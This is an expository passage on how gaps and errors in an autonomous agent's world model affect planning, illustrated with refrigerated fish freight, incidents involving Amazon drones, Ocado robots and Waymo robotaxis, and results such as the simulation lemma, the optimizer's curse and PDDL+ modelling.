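If two situations differ only in something the model leaves out, the agent has to treat them alike, just as it would if they produced the same percepts. Suppose two pallets of fish are on the A1 near Dortmund, both at 4 °C. One holds two-day-old fish that will stay fresh until Frankfurt, and the other holds nine-day-old fish that will spoil on the way. If the model includes the temperature of the fish but not its age, both pallets are in the same state. The agent will either send both to Frankfurt and let the older fish spoil, or divert both to a cold store when the fresher fish could have gone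 on.

More data of the same kind won't fix this. If 70 per cent of warm pallets contain fresh fish, the agent's records will show that warm fish survives the drive 70 per cent of the time. The agent treats spoilage as random, although the age of the fish determines it. After a thousand more trips, it has a better estimate of the 70 per cent but still can't tell which pallets to divert.

Leaving a variable out of the model differs from partial observability. If an agent's model includes the age of the fish but the agent cannot observe it, the agent still has a belief about the age and a reason to ask the sender. An agent whose model lacks the variable cannot form that belief, so it has no reason to ask. The omission still leaves evidence, because the next state no longer depends only on the current modelled state and the action. If pallets from one port keep spoiling at temperatures that other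 pallets survive, the port is probably a proxy for a variable missing from the model.

### A missing exogenous event

The Bremen truck agent could avoid the traffic jam because its builders had included traffic jams in its model. Suppose the police close the A1 after a chemical spill and the truck is stopped there, but the model includes only congestion, not closures. A state that the model rules out, such as a closed A1, keeps a probability of zero under the belief update for partially observable problems, whatever the agent observes. The agent therefore attributes the delay to congestion, expects it to clear in an hour and stays on the A1 when it should have turned off. If the model also leaves out congestion and includes nothing else that could explain a stationary truck, the denominator of the update is zero and the formula gives no new belief.

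An outside event can also affect many agents at once. Suppose each of ten trucks has a 2 per cent chance of failing to leave the depot on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten trucks fail is $0.02^{10}$, or about one in $10^{17}$. If every failure comes from a power cut that stops the whole depot from charging its trucks, the chance is 2 per cent. The records for any single truck look the same in both cases.

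### A fact that has gone stale

A model can include the right variable and still have the wrong value for it. At 8 a.m., the Kassel warehouse reports a free loading bay, but another truck takes it at 10. The load attendant last checked at 8, so it sends the fish there at 2 p.m. A classical planner treats the world as static, so it relies on a report from that morning as much as one from a minute ago.

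If a free bay has a 10 per cent chance of being taken in any given hour, the chance that it is still free after six hours is $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. This overlaps with the previous case because an outside event makes the fact stale, but here the agent needs a fresh reading rather than a larger model.

### What the agent can notice in advance

| What is missing | Can the agent notice before it acts? | How the gap shows up afterwards |
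|---|---|---|
| A precondition | Rarely, because the action looks possible | The action fails, usually at once |
| An effect | Not from its own model | A later step fails, or somebody complains |
| A variable | Not on a single trip | Over many trips, results vary in ways the model cannot explain |
| An exogenous event | Only if it has begun and the agent can receive a report of it | Observations don't fit the predictions |
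| A current value | Yes, if the agent stores the age of each fact and can check again | The agent finds something different from what it recorded |

A stale fact is the easiest gap to catch in advance because the agent already knows what to check and only needs to check it again. For the other gaps, someone usually has to point out what to check, such as a dispatcher who reads the plan and asks whether anyone has called the warehouse. Even a list of what might be missing lets the agent take those gaps into account when it plans. The hardest gap to notice is an effect of the agent's actions that the model leaves out and that harms only outsiders, because all the agent's readings can match its predictions for years.

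### Delivery drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool for accident records, reproduces the National Transportation Safety Board's factual account. The mobile crane arrived on site at 05:30. Amazon's ground crews normally scan the surrounding rooftops in the morning and again around midday. They made the morning scan at about 06:58 and found no obstructions. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. At 09:49 the first drone, on a route with a planned altitude of about 200 feet, struck the boom.

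This looks like a stale fact. As far as the Board's account shows, the scan was correct when the crews made it. When the drone arrived, the scan was almost three hours old and had been wrong for about two hours, and the next one was still about two hours away. The case also partly involves a missing event. A folded crane is no obstacle at 200 feet, but this one had been on the site for nearly an hour and a half before the scan, and somebody was obviously going to raise it.

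The second collision is harder to attribute to the morning scan alone. NTSB Reports (2025) records it separately, at about 09:58. The first drone had left the delivery centre at 09:47 and flown for less than two minutes. If the second flew the same route at a similar speed, it took off about seven minutes after the first had crashed. By then Amazon had lost a drone on that route, which was newer evidence than the scan.

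The Board's text gives no probable cause, so the stale scan is not an established cause of either collision. The scan explains why the planned route crossed the crane, but not why neither drone detected a large crane in daylight, with calm wind and ten miles of visibility. The heights also don't match well, since the crane operator estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet and the first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet.

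Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after that, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. According to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, from the news digest Particle.news, the company's internal review found no fault in the system, and Amazon introduced visual inspections for moving obstructions. A drone can work as designed and still hit a crane if the design relies on two scans a day. How well the new inspections address this risk depends on how often they take place, since this crane went up in half an hour or less.

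### Colliding robots at Erith

The fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, is a reason not to assume that every failure comes from a gap in the model. Ocado is an online grocer whose robots collect customers' orders on a large grid. The fire broke out on 16 July 2021, and around 100 firefighters with fifteen engines took more than thirteen hours to bring it under control (London Fire Brigade, 2021). About 800 staff had left the building before they arrived. The next day, Reuters reported Ocado as saying that a collision of three robots appeared to have caused the fire. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gave the collision as the definite cause.

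Ocado Group did not explain why the robots collided. A late position report would leave the controller with a stale fact. Worn track that lengthens the braking distance would be a missing variable if the controller treats all track alike. But a wheel can also come off a robot when the controller's model is right in every respect, and the resulting collision might look the same. The Fire Brigade's notice from the time lists the cause as under investigation. Without a published explanation, nobody can attribute the collision to a gap in the model, or even say that there was a gap.

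Ocado Group credited its fire attenuation measures with limiting the damage to less than 1 per cent of the grid. Many of these measures followed a safety review in 2019, the year a fire destroyed its Andover warehouse. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* attributes the Andover fire to an electrical fault. The two fires had different origins, so they make a poor comparison, but such measures have an advantage over a better model because they can limit a fire even if nobody foresaw how it would start. They don't prevent the disruption, though, and Ocado still had to cancel thousands of orders after the later fire.

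### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo's cars carry passengers, not freight, but their trouble in San Francisco shows how an agent can handle an event that affects one car and fail when the same event affects a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars' rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

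Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that traffic signals began to fail around noon, and that for several hours its cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

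Waymo pointed out that not all of the stops were related to dark signals, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings doesn't give a failure rate. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. It also counted at least 63 times when people had to retrieve a car manually, which agrees with Waymo's percentage.

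A backlog can arise even if each request stays as simple as before. Suppose each of 100 vehicles in a hypothetical fleet asks for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes three minutes. That makes ten requests an hour, or half an hour of work for one person. If a blackout makes each vehicle ask every 15 minutes, there are 400 requests an hour, which take 20 hours of work. A team of five would be idle most of the time on a normal day but could answer only a quarter of the requests during the blackout.

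Judging by Waymo's account, the cars' model had no variable for the extent of the outage or the length of the queue. In that model, a car at a single broken signal was in much the same state as a car in a blackout, so both stopped to ask for help. One could equally classify the omission as a missing precondition of asking for help (somebody must be free to answer) or as a missing effect (each request makes every other car wait longer). The categories overlap here, and they are mainly useful for suggesting what to add to the model. Waymo added the extent of the outage. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert.

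Some of the cars were blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues in a comment that such a jam may be hard to clear if the driving software and the remote workers both treat each car as independent. Someone may have to free particular cars first, which requires a view of the whole street.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no apparent software failure in Waymo's cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". The city's evidence partly supports his view. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving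 autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company could therefore have noticed the shortage of people to answer calls six months before the blackout, although the cars could not have detected it. San Francisco's officials add that they cannot always separate harm caused by the cars from harm caused by the outage.

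Koopman's explanation is compatible with the missing-variable explanation, because a company also plans with a model of its operations. Both are hard to test further because, according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how many remote operators the company had for each car, or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Gridlock, like dark traffic signals, can stop many cars at once. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge in the gridlock after Independence Day fireworks, which a fix for blackouts would not have prevented.

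### Every usable model omits something

It is fair to object that this argument makes every model risky. Any model small enough to plan with leaves out almost everything, yet most shipments still arrive. Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves think a perfect description of an open environment is generally infeasible, however much effort and data go into it. If every omission is a risk, calling an omission a risk doesn't help an engineer decide what to include.

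An omission matters only if it changes the agent's choice or hides a hazard. The two routes to Frankfurt illustrate the first condition. With a 20 per cent chance of congestion on the A7, an agent that cannot change route on the way chooses the A1, which takes 5.5 hours. If the model leaves out roadworks that raise the true chance to 30 per cent, the A7 would take 5.9 hours on average, so the A1 is still the right choice. If the model instead leaves out a public holiday that lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the A7 would take 5.3 hours on average, and the agent loses an average of 12 minutes by taking the A1. The probability is wrong by 10 percentage points in both cases. There are some mathematical results on how large such losses can get in general.

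Leaving out a variable that would reveal a hazard can cause harm even if it doesn't change the agent's initial choice. For example, an agent transporting fish from Bremerhaven might choose the same route whether or not its model includes the temperature of the fish. But if the refrigeration fails near Dortmund and the model doesn't include the temperature, no alarm goes off and the agent has no reason to look for a cold store.

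This reply is right, but it is more useful after an accident than before one. Checking whether a missing detail would change the choice means comparing the plan with and without it, which requires a model that includes the detail. Engineers can do this for details they left out on purpose, but not for those they never thought of.

An omission can also be harmless for years and then become harmful. Leaving construction cranes out of a map of Tolleson made no difference on days when no crane stood in the drones' way. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and the company says they worked well in smaller outages. A test at that time would probably have shown, correctly, that the cars did not need to know how long the queue was.

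## How much can an inaccurate model cost?

A wrong probability makes the agent's plan worse only if it changes the agent's choice. In the two-route example, the A7 takes $5 + 3q$ hours on average, where $q$ is the probability of congestion, and the A1 always takes 5.5 hours. The A7 is therefore faster on average only when $q$ is below the break-even point of $1/6$.

Suppose the agent estimates $q$ at 0.1 when the true value is 0.3. It takes the A7, expecting a 5.3-hour drive, but the drive takes 5.9 hours on average, 0.4 hours more than the A1. An equally large error adds no time if the estimate is 0.2 and the true value is 0.4, because the agent would take the A1 at either value.

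When the estimate and the true probability $q$ are on opposite sides of the break-even point, the average loss is $3\,|q - 1/6|$ hours. An estimate of 0.16 leads to the wrong road if the true probability is 0.17, but the average loss is only 36 seconds. The average loss from wrongly avoiding the A7 is at most half an hour, while the loss from wrongly taking it can reach two and a half hours if congestion is certain.

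An agent's prediction error can differ from the loss caused by its choice. The agent that estimated 0.1 arrives on average 36 minutes later than it predicted, but the best policy would have saved only 24 of those minutes. This difference in real performance between the best policy and the agent's own is called the policy loss.

### The simulation lemma

In a long Markov decision process, an error at one step also affects where the truck is at later steps, so the losses are harder to calculate. The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on them. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002). *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, the 2002 paper, proves that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in an unfamiliar environment within a reasonable number of steps.

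Take a fixed policy. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the true probability that it leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $R(s)$ the true expected reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The model has $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ instead. Two numbers describe how wrong it is:

- $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference between $R(s)$ and $\hat R(s)$ in any state.
- $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total absolute difference $\sum_{s'} |P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)|$ in any state.

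If the model puts the probability of congestion at 0.20 when it is really 0.21, its probabilities for a congested road and a clear road are each off by 0.01, so the total difference is 0.02.

The values $V$ and $\hat V$ of the policy each satisfy a Bellman equation. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[R(s) - \hat R(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

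Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The reward term is at most $\epsilon_R$, and the last term, an average of gaps multiplied by $\gamma$, is at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the middle term, $V(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the midpoint of that range from every $V(s')$ changes nothing, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. What remains is at most half the range in size, so the middle term is at most $\gamma\epsilon_T / (2(1-\gamma))$. Adding the three limits and solving for $\Delta$ gives

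$$\Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is the form that Lobel and Parr state, including the constants. Kearns and Singh limited the error in each single probability, and later work replaced that condition with the total.

An agent that plans with the model may overrate its own policy by up to $\Delta$ and underrate the best policy by up to $\Delta$, so its policy loss is at most $2\Delta$. The table shows this limit for a model with correct rewards and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. The last two rows use an undiscounted version for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, which suits a single delivery better.

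| Task | Highest possible total reward | Limit on loss, original lemma | Limit on loss, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Discount 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 73 |

At a discount of 0.99, the original limit is almost twice the most the agent could lose, so it is uninformative. $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider, which is 20 at a discount of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The transition error is multiplied by about the square of this horizon, and the reward error only by the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are much less serious than transition errors.

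Lobel and Parr found where the original proof is wasteful. It lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, which after enough steps adds up to more than 100 per cent. They track what the true and predicted distributions still have in common, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1 - \epsilon_T/2)^t$, and obtain

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

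No smaller limit on $\Delta$ is possible, because they construct a pair of models that reaches it. (Doubling it to get the policy loss may still overstate the worst case.)

A limit of 99.5 out of 100 is barely more useful than one of 198, but small errors can be that serious. An invented example, adapted from Lobel and Parr's pair of models, shows how. An operator has to choose between two refrigerated trucks, each of which earns money every day until it breaks down permanently. Truck A earns 1 a day and truck B earns 0.51. According to the model, A has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each day and B never breaks down. In reality, B has the 1 per cent chance and A never breaks down. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, A is worth about 50 under the model and B is worth 51, so the operator buys B. The true values are 100 for A and about 26 for B. An error of one percentage point in each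 truck's daily chance of breaking down has therefore cost the operator about 74 out of a possible 100. Test drives would not easily reveal the error, because a truck with a 1 per cent daily chance of breaking down has a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first hundred days.

Many other errors of the same size do no harm. In slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson writes the lemma as an exact identity in which the transition error appears only as $(P - \hat P)V$, the error multiplied by the values of the states it affects. This product is zero if the model confuses two lay-bys equally far from Frankfurt, but large if it confuses a working truck with a wrecked one.

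This suggests training models to be accurate where the values differ most. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that such bounds are already tight in structure, and argues that progress must come from how a model learns. Lobel and Parr do call the earlier bounds loose, but they also show that the original lemma is the best possible linear approximation for small errors, so it is loose mainly when errors are large or the horizon is long. The training objective also needs care. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives counterexamples in which the objective behind MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model, fails if the environment is random, as road traffic is.

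### When looking less far ahead gives a better plan

If model errors do more harm over longer horizons, an agent with a poor model might do better to plan as if the future mattered less than it does. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies this for models estimated from data. It separates the evaluation discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which is part of the task, from the planner's discount $\gamma$, with $\gamma \le \gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

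The explanation is overfitting. With the rewards fixed, the set of policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the set contains just one policy, barring ties. The set never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises, and for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A larger set makes it more likely that one of its policies looks best because of chance variation in the data.

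With rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ observations of each action in each state, the policy loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best. The term on the left is the price of shortsightedness and falls as $\gamma$ rises. The term on the right is the price of a poor model. It rises with $\gamma$ and falls as data accumulate. The formula explains the direction of the effect, but its numbers are no help in choosing $\gamma$: with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the left-hand term alone is 90 out of a possible 100.

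In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation discount to 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions, and estimated a model from each data set. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. A planner with such a discount looks two or three steps ahead, although the next hundred steps matter in the task.

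They found the same pattern in RockSample, a standard test problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The planner had an accurate model but could sample only some of the possible futures. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth grew as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Because the best discount isn't known in advance, they also tried choosing it by cross-validation, in which the planner makes a policy from part of the data and tests it on the rest. This did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size.

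Shortsighted planning does relatively little harm in the random problems, however, because each action leads to one of five states picked at random, so the effects of a bad choice soon fade. In the fish shipment, the damage from hiring an unrefrigerated truck in Bremerhaven continues until Frankfurt. The harm from a short horizon therefore depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this harm when the model is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a later method that lets the horizon vary from state to state. The agent learns how much model error accumulates around each state and looks less far ahead where there is more of it, which made learning significantly more efficient in the experiments. A truck agent could then plan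 far ahead on a familiar motorway and less far ahead around a warehouse it has never visited.

### The optimizer's curse

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the planned policy kept looking better in the estimated model as the planning discount factor rose, but its true performance improved at first and then got worse. Part of the gap between estimated and true performance arises whenever someone picks the best-looking of several uncertain options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

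Suppose ten routes all take exactly six hours, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The agent picks the route with the shortest estimate, which is usually one it has underestimated. With ten routes, the shortest estimate is too low by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 31 minutes, so the agent expects, on average, to arrive in 5 hours 29 minutes. The choice of route does no harm, since all ten take the same time. But if the agent relies on that estimate to accept a contract for delivery within 5 hours 45 minutes, the delivery will be 15 minutes late.

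The effect does not depend on the routes being equal or on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, applied here to routes. The chosen route's estimate is no longer than the truly fastest route's, and its true duration is no shorter. The chosen route therefore overruns its estimate by at least as much as the fastest route would have. The fastest route's estimate is unbiased, so its average overrun is zero, and the chosen route's average overrun must be zero or more.

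The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. For three routes whose true durations are 20 minutes apart, with the same errors as before, the agent picks the fastest 73 per cent of the time, and the average shortfall is about 11 minutes. The original article gave a shortfall less than half as large. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, traced the mistake to their simulation and published new numbers, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old ones.

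Shared errors also weaken this bias. Suppose two routes are equally fast, and each travel-time estimate is equally likely to be 20 minutes too short or 20 minutes too long. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too short 75 per cent of the time, and the one the agent chooses is 10 minutes too short on average. If both estimates come from the same weather forecast and always err in the same direction, the average error is zero, but the agent gains nothing from comparing the routes.

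Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat estimates with some skepticism and mix them with what the agent knew beforehand. If comparable routes take $m$ on average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent should expect

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

when both distributions are normal. Let $m$ be six hours and $\tau$ ten minutes. An unfamiliar route with an estimate of 5:30 and $\sigma = 20$ minutes then has an expected duration of 5:54. A familiar route with an estimate of 5:45 and $\sigma = 5$ minutes has an expected duration of 5:48, so the agent should take it although its raw estimate is longer. The adjustment can thus change the choice as well as the promised arrival time.

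Ben-Haim asks where these distributions should come from. In a busy network, they can come from the other routes, because a hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the typical duration and spread from all the options together. Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that an article co-written by the post's author did much the same a year later. Ben-Haim's objection still applies to the first delivery to a new kind of warehouse, which has no comparable routes to draw on.

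### The price of merging states

Abstraction is a deliberate inaccuracy, and its cost also has a limit. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider a model that merges two states only if their $Q$-values differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy loss is then at most

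$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Merging two pallets of fish that differ only in the colour of their labels loses nothing, because they have the same $Q$-values. But two warm pallets of different ages have different $Q$-values, because "continue to Frankfurt" earns the full price for one and nothing for the other.

At a discount of 0.95, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ limits the loss to 8 out of a possible 20, and from $\varepsilon = 0.025$ the limit no longer rules out losing all 20. Abel and colleagues used this discount in their experiments, and the actual losses were often far smaller than the limit. In Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide where moving up is always best, merging each row reduces 40 states to ten without any loss. In Taxi, where the agent delivers passengers, simplifying the model caused no loss at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, although the limit allows a loss of 16. At slightly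 larger values, performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the goal: once the model lacks a fact that the agent needs to complete the delivery, the agent earns nothing. In a problem with random transitions and many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually. Freight is more like Taxi, so an operator who keeps simplifying a model may see no harm until deliveries suddenly start to fail.

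Using the $Q$-values is also difficult in practice, because computing them requires solving the full problem, which abstraction was meant to avoid. Abel and colleagues solved it first in their experiments to show what is possible. They also prove a limit on the loss from merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, a similarity that a modeller can check without solving the problem. But for 100 states, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount of 0.95, that limit is about 15,000, while the most that could be lost is 20.

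### What an operator can do with these limits

To apply the simulation lemma, an operator needs $\epsilon_T$, the distance between the model and the true environment, but the operator doesn't know the true environment. Records help, but reaching the required accuracy can take a very large number of trips. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 per cent of the highest possible reward at a discount factor of 0.95, the original lemma requires $\epsilon_T$ to be no more than about 0.0026. For an event with two outcomes, the operator must therefore know the probability to within 0.13 percentage points. If refrigeration fails on 2 per cent of trips, it takes about 11,000 trips to reduce the standard error to that level. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is stricter and it takes about 300,000 trips. The lemma requires this accuracy for every action in every state.

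The lemma uses the model's largest error anywhere, so a single badly modelled depot can make the guarantee useless for the whole network, even if no truck goes there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that depends instead on the model's error and on how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. This is closer to an operator's situation. An operator whose trucks have driven the A7 for years can trust its model of that road, but that record is little help in judging a plan to switch everything to rail.

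The lemma also assumes that the two models have the same states and actions, so it can't account for a missing variable, such as the age of the fish, until somebody adds it. All these limits apply to expected totals. They don't give the chance that a particular load will spoil or that a loss will come near the limit.

For a single decision, the break-even calculation is usually more useful, and it works even when nobody knows an event's probability. Suppose the agent gives congestion on the A7 a probability of 0.2 and so prefers the A1, which it expects to take 5.5 hours rather than 5.6. Its model leaves out road closures, but a dispatcher remembers that a chemical spill once closed the A1 and thinks that being caught behind such a closure would add ten hours. If $r$ is the chance of that, the A1 takes $5.5 + 10r$ hours on average, so the A7 is the faster choice when $r$ is above 1 per cent.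 The dispatcher only has to judge whether $r$ is above that threshold, which is easier than estimating it.

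## How does the model represent processes that the agent starts or must endure?

Once a dispatcher thinks of a road closure that the model lacks, somebody still has to add it in a form the planner can use. A classical planner assumes a static world, so it cannot represent the closure or the gradual decay of the fish.

Many planners use models written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A 2003 version, PDDL2.1, gave actions a duration and a limited way to describe gradual change. But Fox and Long point out in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011, originally 2006) that every change still had to be part of something the agent did. To make the fish decay, the planner would have had to include a "decay" action in its plan and time it correctly. Fox and Long's extension, PDDL+, separates what the agent does from what happens by itself.

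### Actions, processes and events in PDDL+

In PDDL+, an action such as "switch on the refrigeration" happens when the agent chooses it. A process changes a quantity continuously for as long as its conditions hold. An event is instantaneous, like most actions, but it happens as soon as its conditions hold, whether or not the agent chooses it. The table describes the refrigerated truck in these terms, with invented numbers. In the table, $\theta$ is the temperature of the fish in °C, and $L$ is its remaining shelf life in hours at 1 °C.

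| Name | Kind | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | action | there is fuel in the tank | the refrigeration runs |
| Cooling | process | the refrigeration runs | $\theta$ falls by 1.9 °C an hour |
| Warming | process | none: it is 20 °C outside | $\theta$ rises by $0.1\,(20-\theta)$ °C an hour |
| Fuel use | process | the refrigeration runs | the fuel level falls by 3 litres an hour |
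| Tank empty | event | the refrigeration runs and the fuel level is zero | the refrigeration stops |
| Decay | process | the fish is fresh | $L$ falls at a rate that depends on $\theta$ |
| Spoilage | event | the fish is fresh and $L$ is zero | the fish is no longer fresh |

When several processes change the same quantity, PDDL+ adds up their rates. With the refrigeration running, the temperature follows

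$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 0.1\,(20-\theta) - 1.9$$

which is zero at 1 °C, so the fish stays at that temperature. If the tank runs dry, only the warming remains, and after $t$ hours the temperature is $20 - 19e^{-0.1t}$. The fish passes 6 °C after about three hours. The agent started the cooling with an action and an event ended it. Fox and Long call this structure "start-process-stop". The agent can influence when the cooling starts, but once the fuel is gone it has to endure the warming.

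An event must fire the moment its conditions become true, before the agent takes another action. Fox and Long enforce this with an extra clock that starts when an event becomes possible and must stay at zero. Without this rule, a planner could make a bad plan look good by delaying a spoilage event until after delivery.

A PDDL+ plan lists only the agent's actions and their times. To check it, a program has to simulate the processes and work out which events they trigger. Checking the start and end of each action is not enough, as Fox and Long show with a simplified model of the Mars probe Beagle 2. In one plan, the probe's battery starts 45 per cent full and drops to its lowest level, about 20 per cent, when rising solar power catches up with demand. This happens 2.95 hours after dawn, when no activity begins or ends. Similarly, a load of fish could be at 1 °C at the start and end of a long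 drive but far too warm in the middle.

Leaving processes out of the plan keeps it short. Fox and Long sketch a plan with two power-consuming activities that would need 28 further actions in PDDL2.1, most of which only synchronize the simulated charging and discharging. But a dispatcher who reads the short plan doesn't see the spoilage that a detour is meant to prevent. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) develops a framework for contrastive explanations of such plans, which answer questions like "why stop in Kassel instead of driving on?"

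### How fast the fish decays

The Bremen agents calculated the loss of shelf life from the Arrhenius law, a rule from chemistry for how the rate of a reaction rises with temperature:

$$k(T) = A\,e^{-E_a/(RT)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvin, $R$ is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole and kelvin) and $A$ is a constant. The activation energy $E_a$ determines how sensitive the rate is to temperature. Dividing by the rate at the recommended temperature $T_0$ removes $A$ and gives the relative rate

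$$r(T) = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T_0} - \frac{1}{T}\right)\right]$$

For the fish, $T_0$ is 1 °C, or 274.15 K. With an illustrative activation energy of 80 kJ/mol, $r$ at 6 °C is about 1.9, so an hour at 6 °C uses up 1.9 hours of shelf life. If the fish starts with a shelf life of $L_0$, what remains after time $t$ is

$$L(t) = L_0 - \int_0^t r(T(\tau))\,d\tau$$

Suppose the fish leaves Bremerhaven with eight hours of shelf life, and the drive to Frankfurt takes 5.5 hours. If the refrigeration works, the fish arrives with 2.5 hours to spare. If the tank runs dry at departure, the integral reaches eight hours after about 4 hours 45 minutes, and the fish spoils about 45 minutes before it reaches Frankfurt.

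The integral also shows why a simple temperature alarm is a poor guide, which is one reason Jedermann and colleagues give for using a quality model. Half an hour at 10 °C would set off an alarm, but it shortens shelf life by only about one hour more than half an hour at 1 °C does. The average temperature can also mislead, because the decay rate rises more steeply as the fish warms. Fish that spends half the trip at 1 °C and half at 11 °C decays about 18 per cent faster than fish that stays at 6 °C throughout.

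The formula must use the temperature of the fish, and temperatures can differ by 5 °C or more along a single container. While a container was cooling to deep-freeze temperatures, differences of up to 10 °C remained after five hours.

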